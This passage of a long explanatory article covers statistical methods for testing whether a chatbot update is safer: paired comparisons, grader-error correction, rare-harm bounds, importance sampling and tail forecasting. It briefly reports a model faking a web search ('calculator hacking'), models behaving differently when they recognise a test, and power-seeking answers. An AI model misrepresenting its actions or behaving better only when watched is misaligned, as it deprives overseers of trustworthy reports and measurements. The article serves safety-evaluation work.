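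OpenAI's published scores for the October update also can't show whether that version of GPT-5 had caught up with GPT-4o on the group's prompts. They compare it only with an earlier version of GPT-5, and they have no category for eating disorders. They do show some progress on the same topics. For example, the score for acceptable replies on self-harm intent rose from 0.874 to 0.933.

Pairing can also change a release decision. In the earlier example, a company's current assistant gave 12 harmful replies in 500 conversations and the candidate gave 6. If all 18 came from different conversations, chance would produce a gap this large about 24% of the time. But if the candidate failed only in conversations where the current version also failed, the two would differ on six conversations, all in the candidate's favour, which would happen by chance only 3% of the time. A pessimistic estimate would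 then put the candidate's harmful reply rate roughly 0.4 percentage points below the current version's, whereas treating the samples as separate put it 0.2 points above. With the same totals and a tolerance of 0.1 points, the candidate would pass a non-inferiority test when the conversations are paired and fail it when they are treated as separate samples.

Zhang and colleagues give the general formula:

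variance of the difference = variance of current + variance of candidate − 2 × covariance

The covariance is positive when the versions tend to fail on the same cases. It is zero when the versions are tested on separate samples, so there is nothing to subtract. To use the covariance, testers have to keep each version's result on every case, because they can't work out the overlap from totals alone.

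### How many cases a comparison needs

Let d be the true difference between the versions' harm rates and D the share of cases on which they differ. To have an 80% chance of detecting d at the usual 5% threshold, a paired comparison needs roughly this many cases:

number of cases ≈ 7.85 × (D − d²) / d²

The constant 7.85 comes from the chosen threshold and power. For the company, d is 1.2 percentage points if the update really halves the rate of harm from 2.4% to 1.2%. The number of conversations it needs depends on how often the versions differ.

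| Conversations on which the versions differ | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 1.2% (the candidate fails only where the current version does) | about 650 |
| 2.0% | about 1,080 |
| 3.6% (the versions never fail on the same conversation) | about 1,950 |

Because the formula divides by the square of d, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many cases. If GPT-5 really were 9 points more harmful than GPT-4o and the two models' failures were unrelated, a test with 120 prompts would detect the difference only about 30% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 460 prompts, or about 190 if the models differed on only a fifth of prompts.

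A developer doesn't know D before the test, but can estimate it by running both versions on a few hundred cases. The formula doesn't help with harms so rare that the sample is likely to contain none.

For a non-inferiority test, the relevant distance is between the true change and the tolerance. Suppose an update has no overall effect, the two versions differ on 1% of cases, and the tolerance is 0.5 points. About 2,500 cases then give the update an 80% chance of passing. The conservative formula that Zhang and colleagues applied to handwritten digits requires about 720,000, because it can't use the fact that these two versions rarely differ. The researchers suggest that tests accounting for the observed variation would be a useful extension.

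### Repeated replies and similar prompts

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmful reply one time and an acceptable one the next. If two identical versions each reply harmfully to a certain prompt 30% of the time, a single reply from each will receive different labels 42% of the time. This weakens the advantage of pairing. Testers can reduce the noise by averaging several replies to each prompt, but adding prompts improves the comparison more than adding replies does.

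The loss depends on how similar the replies to one prompt are. If each prompt yields m replies, and the correlation between the labels of two replies to the same prompt is r, then N replies are worth only this many replies to different prompts:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here are three ways of spending 1,000 graded replies on a version with a harm rate of 20%, assuming a correlation of 0.5.

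| Design | Effective number | Standard error of the harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, one reply each | 1,000 | 1.3 points |
| 100 prompts, ten replies each | 182 | 3.0 points |
| 10 prompts, 100 replies each | 20 | 9.0 points |

*AI Gave Them Harmful Advice Half the Time* (Vilcarino, 2025) describes a study that the Center for Countering Digital Hate published in August 2025. The center's researchers posed as three 13-year-olds with 20 prompts each and collected 1,200 replies from ChatGPT, an average of 20 per prompt. More than half of the replies were harmful. If replies to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the 1,200 replies would provide about as much information as 114 replies to 114 different prompts.

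The October comparison may have had the same weakness. Quinn describes 120 prompts, but *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), which reports a rerun of the group's test on newer models, describes 30, ten on each of three topics. If each model's 120 replies were four replies to each of 30 prompts, they would be equivalent to about 48 independent replies at the same correlation. The interval for separate samples would then widen, running from 11 points in GPT-5's favour to 29 points against it.

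Stamatis and colleagues collected 100 replies from each model to each prompt. They compared six general-purpose models with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by the company that employs most of the researchers. Their significance tests treat every reply as an independent case, which can be badly misleading, as another of their benchmarks shows. That benchmark measures how directly models answer questions about suicide, six of which clinicians had rated as very high risk. GPT-5.1 answered those six directly in 82 of 600 replies, and the paper reports a highly significant difference from Ash. But 81 of the 82 direct answers were to a single question. The two models differed clearly on one question and were nearly tied on the other five.

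The fault on that one question may need urgent repair, and 100 replies are a good way to confirm it, but they don't show how GPT-5.1 would handle a seventh question. For that, a tester should average each version's scores on each prompt, subtract one version's average from the other's, and treat the six differences, one per prompt, as the data points.

Different prompts can also resemble one another. If a tester writes ten variations on one request, or takes twenty conversations from the same user, a version that fails on one will probably fail on the rest. Zhang and colleagues warn that shared documents, writers or annotation batches can break the assumption that cases are independent. The tester should then analyse whole clusters, for example by taking one average per user, and count users rather than conversations when deciding whether the sample is large enough.

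### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

So far the labels have been correct, but real graders make mistakes. A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of truly harmful replies that it labels harmful. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of acceptable replies that it also labels harmful. Anyone who knows both can correct a measured harm rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

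Stamatis and colleagues provide one of the few published estimates of a grader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate on real conversations. They used an AI grader to find signs of suicide or self-injury risk in what users told Ash. Clinicians who couldn't see the grader's labels then reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations and found 6 with such signs. The grader had flagged all 6, along with 5 of the other 594, so its sensitivity was 100% and its false-alarm rate about 0.8%. But it flagged 1.8% of conversations in total, nearly double the 1.0% in which clinicians found signs of risk, because when harm is rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce as many false flags as correct ones.

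If the company's grader is equally accurate at spotting harmful replies, its measured rates of 2.4% and 1.2% become about 1.6% and 0.4% after correction. The gap between the versions is still about 1.2 points, but the candidate now appears to remove three-quarters of the harm instead of half.

These corrected figures depend on the grader's error rates, which are uncertain. The 95% interval for its false-alarm rate runs from 0.3% to 1.9%. At the upper end, false alarms alone could account for all six of the candidate's replies that were graded harmful. The estimate of the grader's sensitivity is based on only six conversations. The true sensitivity could be as low as 54%, in which case the true gap between the versions would be more than 2 points.

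The correction also assumes that the grader is equally accurate on both versions, and an update can easily make that false. According to Quinn, the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that GPT-5 often placed warnings right beside dangerous content. A grader that treats warnings as a sign of safety would miss more of GPT-5's harmful replies than of GPT-4o's. Suppose two versions both reply harmfully 2% of the time, but the grader catches 90% of the older version's harmful replies and only 60% of the newer one's. The measured rates are then 1.8% and 1.2%, so the update seems to have cut harmful replies by a third, even though the true rate is unchanged.

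To detect this, people should regrade random samples of each version's replies without knowing which version wrote them. The samples must include replies the grader passed, or nobody will find the harmful ones it missed.

Even a change in how testers use the same grader can look like a change in safety. Stamatis and colleagues ran their grader four times on each conversation. In a September sample of 10,000 conversations, it flagged 576 at least once. In a December sample of the same size, they counted only conversations flagged at least three times, because clinicians couldn't keep up with the false alarms. That count was 224, which is 61% lower. But only 258 of the September conversations had been flagged at least three times, and chance could explain a fall from 258 to 224.

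Harm rates from different studies are even harder to compare. Stamatis and colleagues found that an average of 20% of GPT-5's replies to the group's original prompts were harmful, while the group itself had found 53%. Stamatis and colleagues used their own settings and grading instructions, and they reported replies to follow-up messages separately. They found GPT-5.1 much worse than GPT-5, at 52%. The comparison between the two models is more informative because the same grader and procedure produced both numbers, although it still uses only 30 prompts.

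### Labelling only the disagreements

Human labels are usually the most expensive part of a comparison, but for some updates a developer can avoid buying most of them. Suppose a company updates a filter that either allows or blocks each message, and runs the old and new filters on the same 10,000 messages. They give the same verdict on 9,700. On each of those messages, the filters are either both right or both wrong, so the 9,700 don't affect the difference in error rates and the company doesn't need to label them to measure it.

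Balachandran bases a method on this identity. Let A be 1 when the versions give different outputs and 0 when they agree, and let L be the candidate's loss on a case minus the current version's. Then L is zero whenever A is zero, and so:

true difference = average of L = average of (L × A)

If a mistake counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, the difference between the two versions' average scores can't be larger than the share of cases on which they disagree. The filters disagree on 3% of these messages, so the new one can't be more than 3 percentage points worse on them, even if it is wrong every time the two differ. If the company tolerates a filter that is up to 5 points worse, it could release the new one without labelling any messages.

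With a tolerance of 1 point, the company needs some labels, but only among the 300 disagreements. It can label a random sample of them and weight each labelled case to represent those it skipped. If it labels a third, each counts three times. An AI model can help decide which disagreements are most worth labelling. A poor model wastes labels but doesn't invalidate the result, as long as every disagreement keeps some minimum chance of selection. Adding cases because they turned out badly, for instance after a user complaint, would bias the estimate.

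Balachandran replayed more than 14,000 streams of data over 785 pairs of versions. For updates that needed labels, the method used a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling the whole sample. It approved 56% of the harmless updates without any labels. In theory, the saving grows as disagreements become rarer, because ordinary labelling uses almost all its labels on cases where the two versions agree.

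Developers can certify an update as safe if its disagreement rate is low, but a higher rate doesn't show that the update is harmful. One of Balachandran's test updates simplified a model's final layer to make the model cheaper to run, and this lowered accuracy by a median of 14 points. Developers might expect such a change to be as harmless as storing the weights at lower precision, which barely affected accuracy in the same experiments.

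The method also remains valid when the developer checks the results continuously. An ordinary test at the 5% level assumes one look at the data. A developer who looks ten times, at evenly spaced intervals, and stops as soon as the result is significant will find a false effect about 19% of the time. Balachandran uses a *confidence sequence*, a range recalculated after each case that has a 95% chance of containing the true difference throughout the test. The developer can therefore stop whenever the range gives a clear answer. The guarantee weakens if traffic changes during the test. When Balachandran simulated sudden bursts of unusual traffic, the ranges failed to contain the true difference about 16% of the time. Using only recent cases to calculate the ranges reduced this to 6.5%.

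All of this requires that the old and new versions can give identical outputs and that the loss depends only on the output and the correct answer. The language models in the experiments had at most 1.4 billion parameters and classified text. Balachandran explicitly excludes open-ended text that a person or model has to judge. Two chatbot replies to the same message almost always differ in wording, so nearly every case would count as a disagreement and need a label.

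A developer might try to make the method workable by having an AI grader label both replies and sending people only the cases where the labels differ. That would save work, but the guarantee would no longer hold, because no person would see a case where the grader wrongly passed a harmful reply from the candidate and also passed the current version's reply. The method is best suited to the filters, routers and classifiers around a chatbot, where a change of verdict is easy to recognise.

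### The best of many candidates

A developer usually builds more than one candidate. It may train dozens with different data or settings, test them all and choose the one with the best score, which is probably partly due to luck. Suppose a developer tests 20 candidates that are all exactly as safe as the current version, and the standard error of each result is 1 point. The candidate with the best score will on average appear almost 1.9 points safer than the current version.

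A harmful candidate can pass a strict test by the same luck. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, each 2.05 points worse than the current version, just over the tolerance of 2 points. They gave every candidate a non-inferiority test on 2,048 cases and released one if any passed. At least one passed in 97.5% of trials, although each candidate had only about a 3.6% chance, judging by that overall result. This risk differs from that of testing one candidate in many subgroups, where the candidate has to pass every test.

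Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of candidates reduced bad releases to 3.0%. This correction also makes the test harder for good candidates to pass. With 100 candidates, a good one needs about 2.8 times as many cases to keep an 80% chance of passing.

Choosing a single candidate on development data, then testing it once on cases that played no part in the choice, usually requires less testing. The developer can compare candidates on the development data as often as it likes. It can also fix the order of the candidates beforehand, test each at the full 5% threshold and stop at the first failure. That works well only if the most promising candidate comes first. If the developer repairs a candidate after it fails, the repaired version is a new candidate and needs fresh test cases, unless the original plan allowed for repeated attempts.

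Some developers now automate this search. *Safin-1.5* (Safin Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes a model that improves through repeated rounds of attack and repair. In each round, the system adopts whichever update most improves measured safety while the model still follows instructions and answers harmless requests. Unless the developers retest the chosen update on new attacks, its measured gain will on average be too large. Selection alone could easily account for a gain of a percentage point or two, but it can't plausibly explain the model's biggest reported improvement, a fall from 82% to 14% in the success rate of one jailbreak method.

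*BRIDGE*, an October 2026 preprint by Dwi Sunaryono, offers a way to choose and judge an update when no additional labelled data are available. The procedure divides 1,800 labelled cases into three equal parts and then works as follows:

1. Choose the best candidate using two of the parts, and measure its gain over the current version on the third.
2. Repeat this until each part has served once as the judge, and combine the three sets of results.
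3. Draw 20,000 random resamples of the combined results and find the gain that 95% of them exceed.
4. Accept an update only if that gain is above a margin fixed in advance. Otherwise keep the current version.

Cases that the procedure never uses then show whether each accepted update was really better. Sunaryono counts an update that is no better as a false improvement. The usual rule accepts any update with a measured gain. On 11 new datasets, 19.1% of the updates accepted by that rule were false improvements, compared with 1.1% of those accepted with *BRIDGE*. On 12 clinical prediction tasks, the share was 20% with the usual rule and zero with *BRIDGE*.

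Small gains are more likely to be false improvements than large ones. Across five datasets, 38–64% of the updates that the usual rule accepted on a gain of half a point or less were false improvements, compared with 0–4% of those that gained more than 2 points. A gate could let through fewer false improvements simply by rejecting almost everything, so Sunaryono also compared the updates *BRIDGE* accepted with random samples of the same size from those the usual rule accepted. The random samples contained more false improvements.

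The evidence comes from one author and from conventional classifiers such as decision trees, so it may not carry over to chatbots. After accepting an update, the procedure chooses again using all 1,800 cases and deploys the new winner, which may not be one of the candidates judged on the three parts. The guarantee therefore concerns how often the procedure makes mistakes over many tasks. A developer worried about a particular release would still want to test the exact version users will receive.

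### Slow decline over many updates

A system can get worse over time even if every update is tested correctly. Feng and colleagues studied rules for approving changes to deployed machine-learning systems. According to Balachandran, they found that quality can drift downward when each approval tolerates a slight decline, a problem called *bio-creep*. Some updates pass by luck even though their decline exceeds the tolerance, while others stay within it but cause small declines that add up.

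An *error budget* limits the risk that harmful updates pass by luck. If ten harmful updates each have a 5% chance of passing, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets through. The developer can instead set 5% as the total risk for the system's life and divide it among updates. Balachandran suggests one schedule in which each share is proportional to 1/k², where k is the update's place in the sequence. The first update then gets a threshold of about 3%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however many updates follow. The extra testing is manageable, since the tenth update needs about 2.5 times as many cases as the first and the hundredth about four times as many.

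Balachandran presents this budget as a control on bio-creep, but it covers only updates that exceed their own tolerance. Permitted losses can still add up when every update passes correctly. Zhang and colleagues list remedies for this, including dividing a total tolerance among the updates and comparing every candidate with a fixed reference such as the original version, as Lonkar does for protected measures.

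Dividing the tolerance among updates quickly increases the number of test cases needed. If a developer accepts a total loss of 2 points over ten updates, each gets 0.2 points. For an update with no net effect, a test with that tolerance needs about 100 times as many cases as one with a tolerance of 2 points. Comparing each candidate with the original allows the full 2 points every time. The number of cases this requires rises more slowly, as the versions grow apart and pairing becomes less effective. If the share of cases on which the candidate and the original differ grew from 1% to 10%, the test would need ten times as many cases.

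The developer has to keep the original version working and run it on current cases, because its old scores came from old traffic. Comparison with the original also protects only the level of safety that the system started with. If five updates have together reduced harm by 8 points, a sixth could increase it by 10 and still pass a test against the original that allows a 2-point increase. So the developer should also compare each candidate with the current version, and release it only if it passes both tests.

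## Bounding rare and severe harms

All the comparisons so far relied on counting failures. For the most severe harms, such as usable help with a chemical weapon, a test sample will often contain no failures, even if the system will cause many after release. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events developers never observed are likely to become prominent at the scale of public use.

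### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose every conversation has the same chance p of a serious failure, independently of the others. The chance that n conversations all pass is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

The *rule of three* gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

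| Clean conversations | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day in a service with a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | up to 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | up to 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | up to 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. But a version that fails once in 10,000 conversations, which is 100 times a day in this service, would still get through a test of 1,000 conversations without a failure about 90% of the time. A developer who wants more confidence needs more test cases. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that works at any confidence level. At 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.6.

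*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. If a grader finds no harmful replies in n conversations, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, but it rises to 5/n if the grader catches only 60% of harmful replies. With 1,000 conversations, the higher bound is 0.5%, or up to 5,000 failures a day for a system that handles a million conversations daily.

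The rule is also of little use when some failures are certain to occur. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver problems, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected a few cases, so they added a comparison group of similar size. Someone testing an update has the same reason to add one if the current version already fails occasionally.

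### Comparing two rare rates

Suppose the current version fails once in 10,000 conversations and the candidate once in 20,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, a developer needs this many conversations per version:

7.85 × (0.0001 + 0.00005) / 0.00005² ≈ 470,000

In 470,000 conversations, the current version would fail 47 times on average and the candidate 24 times. Running both versions on the same conversations reduces the number needed to about 157,000 at best, if the candidate fails only where the current version does. Grading errors could also hide the real failures. The AI grader that Stamatis and colleagues tested wrongly flagged about 0.8% of conversations. At that rate, it would raise roughly 4,000 false alarms in 470,000 conversations, compared with the current version's 47 real failures.

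With smaller samples, both versions may pass every case. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* notes that the ratio of two risks is undefined when the comparison group has no events. After 1,000 conversations without a failure from each version, either failure rate could still be anywhere from zero to 0.3%, so the test can't show which version is safer.

Sometimes the developer already knows the current version's failure rate from months of live use. If it is 1 in 10,000, the developer can show that the candidate is no worse by testing it on 30,000 conversations and finding no failures. A candidate as harmful as the current version would pass this test only 5% of the time. But a candidate that halves the rate would pass only 22% of the time, and one that cuts it by 90% would pass 74% of the time. By using the rule of three, the developer can protect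 users from a worse version with a manageable amount of testing, but will also reject many improvements.

### Oversampling risky cases

Most conversations carry almost no risk of severe harm, so testing a random sample wastes effort. A developer can instead test risky conversations more heavily and weight the results by how common they are.

Suppose a classifier marks 1% of conversations as risky. The developer tests 5,000 of these and finds 50 failures, a rate of 1%, so marked conversations contribute about 100 failures per million conversations overall. The developer also tests 5,000 unmarked conversations and finds no failures. By the rule of three, unmarked conversations could still contribute almost 600 failures per million. The developer has a good estimate of the failure rate in marked conversations, but the overall bound still depends mostly on the unmarked ones.

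The general method is called *importance sampling*. Let p(x) be the probability of case x in ordinary use, q(x) its probability in the test, and h(x) 1 if the case is a failure and 0 otherwise. Then:

estimated failure rate = average of h(x) × p(x) / q(x) over the tested cases

If the test makes some failure 10,000 times more common than in ordinary use, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as every failure that can happen in ordinary use can also happen in the test. If the test produces some kind of failure only very rarely, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing in the results will reveal the problem.

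Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods against known probabilities. They estimated how often each of three very small language models, given random text, would choose a particular unlikely next token (a word or part of one). To establish the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, they ran each model on over 4 billion random inputs per type of text. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that favoured the target token, did better than extrapolating from the models' internal activity, and both did better than random sampling.

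*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) identifies a weakness in both the method and its evaluation. For the rarest tokens, the search often finds no input that makes the model produce the token, so the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is undefined at zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities. A developer testing a real system doesn't have those probabilities, and could easily mistake a failed search for evidence that the model is safe.

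In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to whole replies. They first gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, and compared the results from one reply per request with those from 10,000.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one try | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 tries |
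|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Grading errors could account for some of this increase. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests. The result for Olmo-3-7B shows that the AI grader wrongly flagged Olmo's replies less often than that, but it may have made more mistakes on other models' replies.

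To avoid generating 10,000 replies per request, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe copy of each model by weakening the internal activity associated with refusing. They tuned the copy on a tenth of the requests, used it to generate 1,000 replies to each request, and weighted each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies. In their experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they report estimating probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

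The comparison is weakest for the rarest harms. If one of 10,000 replies is harmful, the 95% interval for the model's true rate runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, so agreement with that result proves little. The comparison also left out requests that produced no harmful replies in 10,000 attempts. The method needs the model's weights, so customers of a hosted model can't use it.

Even precise estimates for fixed requests can be a poor guide to the risk in actual use, because users phrase things in their own way. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target. For one request, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from 0.02% to 45% with the most dangerous rewording. In a direct check on 100 requests, with 100 replies per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the originals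 and 61% of their most dangerous rewordings.

### Scoring how close a reply came to failure

A pass or fail label discards information, because some passes are much closer to failure than others. If testers can score closeness, they can break one very rare event into several common ones. With rising thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on up to failure:

P(failure) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂, given score ≥ L₁) × … × P(failure, given the last threshold)

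An event with a probability of one in a million can be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten once the previous step has happened. At each step, the tester keeps the cases closest to failure, makes varied copies of them and measures what fraction pass the next threshold. The copies have to resemble the cases that would get that far in ordinary use, or the probabilities estimated for later steps will be wrong.

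Parulekar and Liu applied this *splitting* method to the internal activity of small models like those Wu and Hilton used. The copies came from an approximation of the models' real activity, so the estimates can be biased. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting beat the strongest earlier method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted for much more, one of Wu and Hilton's methods could do better because it tended to overestimate. That tendency is reassuring when judging the candidate alone, but in a comparison, overestimating the current version's harm makes the candidate look better than it is.

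### Extrapolating from the worst observed cases

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used closeness to failure to make forecasts. For each query, they measured the probability p that the model would produce a given harmful output, even if it hadn't done so in the test. They then converted p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the highest scores, the share S of queries above a given score often follows a straight line:

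ln S = a × score + b

They fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The forecast for the highest score among n queries is −(ln n + b) / a. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. In an invented example, that factor is 0.75.

| Number of queries | Highest chance of a harmful reply to any one query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.01% |
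| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 5.4% |

In the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast results for larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They tested two Claude models and their base models. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or a key word in it. They compared their method with a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table converts their average errors into multiples of the true value.

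| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any query | about 50-fold | about 235-fold |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold | about 6-fold | about 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | about 20-fold | about 330-fold |

Of the forecasts of the highest probability, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Forecasts were more accurate with larger tests, and those that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal forecast.

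In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 full replies to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for the key word anywhere in them. The typical error fell to about 1.5-fold, and 75% of the time the forecasts correctly predicted when some query would succeed on more than half of attempts. In another experiment, the method forecast how often versions of Claude given different instructions would choose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions. Its average error was 5 percentage points, but 14 points on questions where no instruction in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not.

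These forecasts assume that the line stays straight beyond the test data and that the test queries are of the same kinds as later ones. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 was about 60 times too low.

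Schwarzer and Niekum show that the method tends to overestimate when the line is straight, which fits the low share of underestimates on Jones and colleagues' machine-written queries. It can badly underestimate if a dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear after release. They propose training models so that such forecasts become more accurate, and this training reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a median factor of 3.3. But the training is itself an update whose effects need testing. They still prefer extrapolation to oversampling for severe failures, because deliberately causing many such failures can be dangerous even during a test.

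Angell and colleagues also predicted the worst risk among unseen queries, but without extending a line. If F is the share of tested queries whose risk is at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. Their predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because they split 7,725 reworded requests at random and used 30% to predict the rest. Almost every "unseen" query was therefore a rewording of a request they had already tested. The formula also can't predict a risk higher than the highest among the tested queries.

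### Comparing two uncertain forecasts

An update decision requires two of these estimates, one for the deployed system and one for the candidate, and both may be wrong. If each is typically off by a factor of ten, a forecast that the candidate halves the rate of severe harm is very weak evidence that it does. The forecasts are more useful for spotting a candidate that is hundreds of times worse.

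Jones and colleagues made this kind of comparison for a different purpose, using forecasts to choose which of two models would write more effective attack prompts on a fixed budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, while always making the more common choice would have been right 54% of the time. When the true results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts' accuracy rose to 79%.

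Small samples can also make two versions look different when they aren't. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) compared a language model with a copy whose inputs contained random noise, to see whether the noise changed the tail index, a number that describes how slowly toxicity scores become rarer as they get more extreme. With 2,000 prompts per version, the index differed by 0.28, nearly three times the smallest difference Zhou considered worth reporting. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Detecting a true difference d in the index takes about 15.7/d² extreme scores per version, so a difference of 0.1 requires about 1,570. If the top 5% of scores count as extreme, that means about 31,400 prompts per version.

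The errors in two forecasts may partly cancel if both tests lack the same dangerous kind of prompt, but a developer can't count on this because the update may have changed how the model responds to those prompts. Importance sampling is a better way to pair the versions. The developer can sample replies from one unsafe twin and weight each reply twice, once by its probability under the current version and once by its probability under the candidate. Both estimates then use the same replies and grades, so some of the noise cancels. Angell and colleagues didn't test this, and it would work only if the twin also produced any new kinds of harmful reply the update introduced.

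### When knowing how a safeguard works can replace counting

Wu and Hilton give an example of a probability that can be estimated by reasoning but not by testing. SHA-256 is a standard program that turns any input into a code of 256 binary digits. Nobody could find an input that produces a particular code, so testing would give an estimate of zero. But anyone who knows that the codes behave like random numbers can estimate the probability as 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

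People also often multiply the failure rates of layers of protection, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose a filter misses 1% of harmful requests, the model complies with 1 in 1,000, and a second filter misses 1% of harmful replies. Multiplying these gives one failure in 10 million harmful requests. If one harmful request in 100,000 uses a code that defeats all three layers, the true rate is at least 100 times higher than the calculated rate.

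Testers can avoid that assumption by measuring each layer only on cases that got past the earlier ones, as in the splitting formula. They need enough of these cases at every stage, so they may have to collect or write many requests that get past the first filter.

An argument from design is strongest when the safeguard works regardless of what the model writes. For example, a customer-service assistant with no access to the payment system can't issue a refund. Observing a million conversations without a refund would add little to that argument. A few direct attempts to make a payment through the assistant's connection would be a better check.

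Such an argument covers only the route that the safeguard blocks. The same assistant could still persuade a customer to send money to the wrong account. The argument also has to hold for the candidate, and an update can undermine it even if the safeguard is unchanged. For example, a filter trained on one model's internal representations can fail silently on the next model.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't support this kind of argument, because it makes harmful replies less likely but not impossible. Angell and colleagues tested five models, all with safety training. When requests were repeated enough times, each model answered at least 17% of them with a reply graded harmful.

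## Testing under conditions close to real use

A developer can measure precisely how often a model fails on a set of dangerous requests and still not know how often it will fail in use. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method that tests a candidate model on ordinary conversations, along with a record of how the method's forecasts turned out.

### What hard tests leave out

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports GPT-5.4 Thinking's results on OpenAI's hard prompts and, after its release in March 2026, in ChatGPT. The hard prompts come from earlier models' failures in real conversations.

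| Disallowed replies | On hard prompts | In use, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 |

On hard prompts, the model failed less than half as often for sexual content as for graphic violence. In use, it gave eight times as many disallowed sexual replies as graphically violent ones, presumably because far more people ask for them. The rate in use depends on both how often users make a request and how often the model mishandles it. A hard test measures only how often the model mishandles requests, using prompts chosen for their difficulty.

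Unusual prompts can also cause grading errors. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the score on hateful content drops from 0.943 to 0.868 with the new model. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies permit such translations.

Tests cover only the faults that someone thought of. GPT-5.1 had a new fault that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. A developer is unlikely to test for this behavior before seeing it.

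A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Suppose two versions each misbehave in 10% of cases when they suspect nothing and never when they suspect a test. If the current version recognises 20% of the test cases and the candidate 60%, they will score 8% and 4%. The candidate appears to misbehave half as often, but both versions would misbehave equally often in use. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) notes that a model may act carelessly because it mistakes its situation for a toy environment.

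### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's alternative, *deployment simulation*, works as follows:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current version. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, using an AI auditor.
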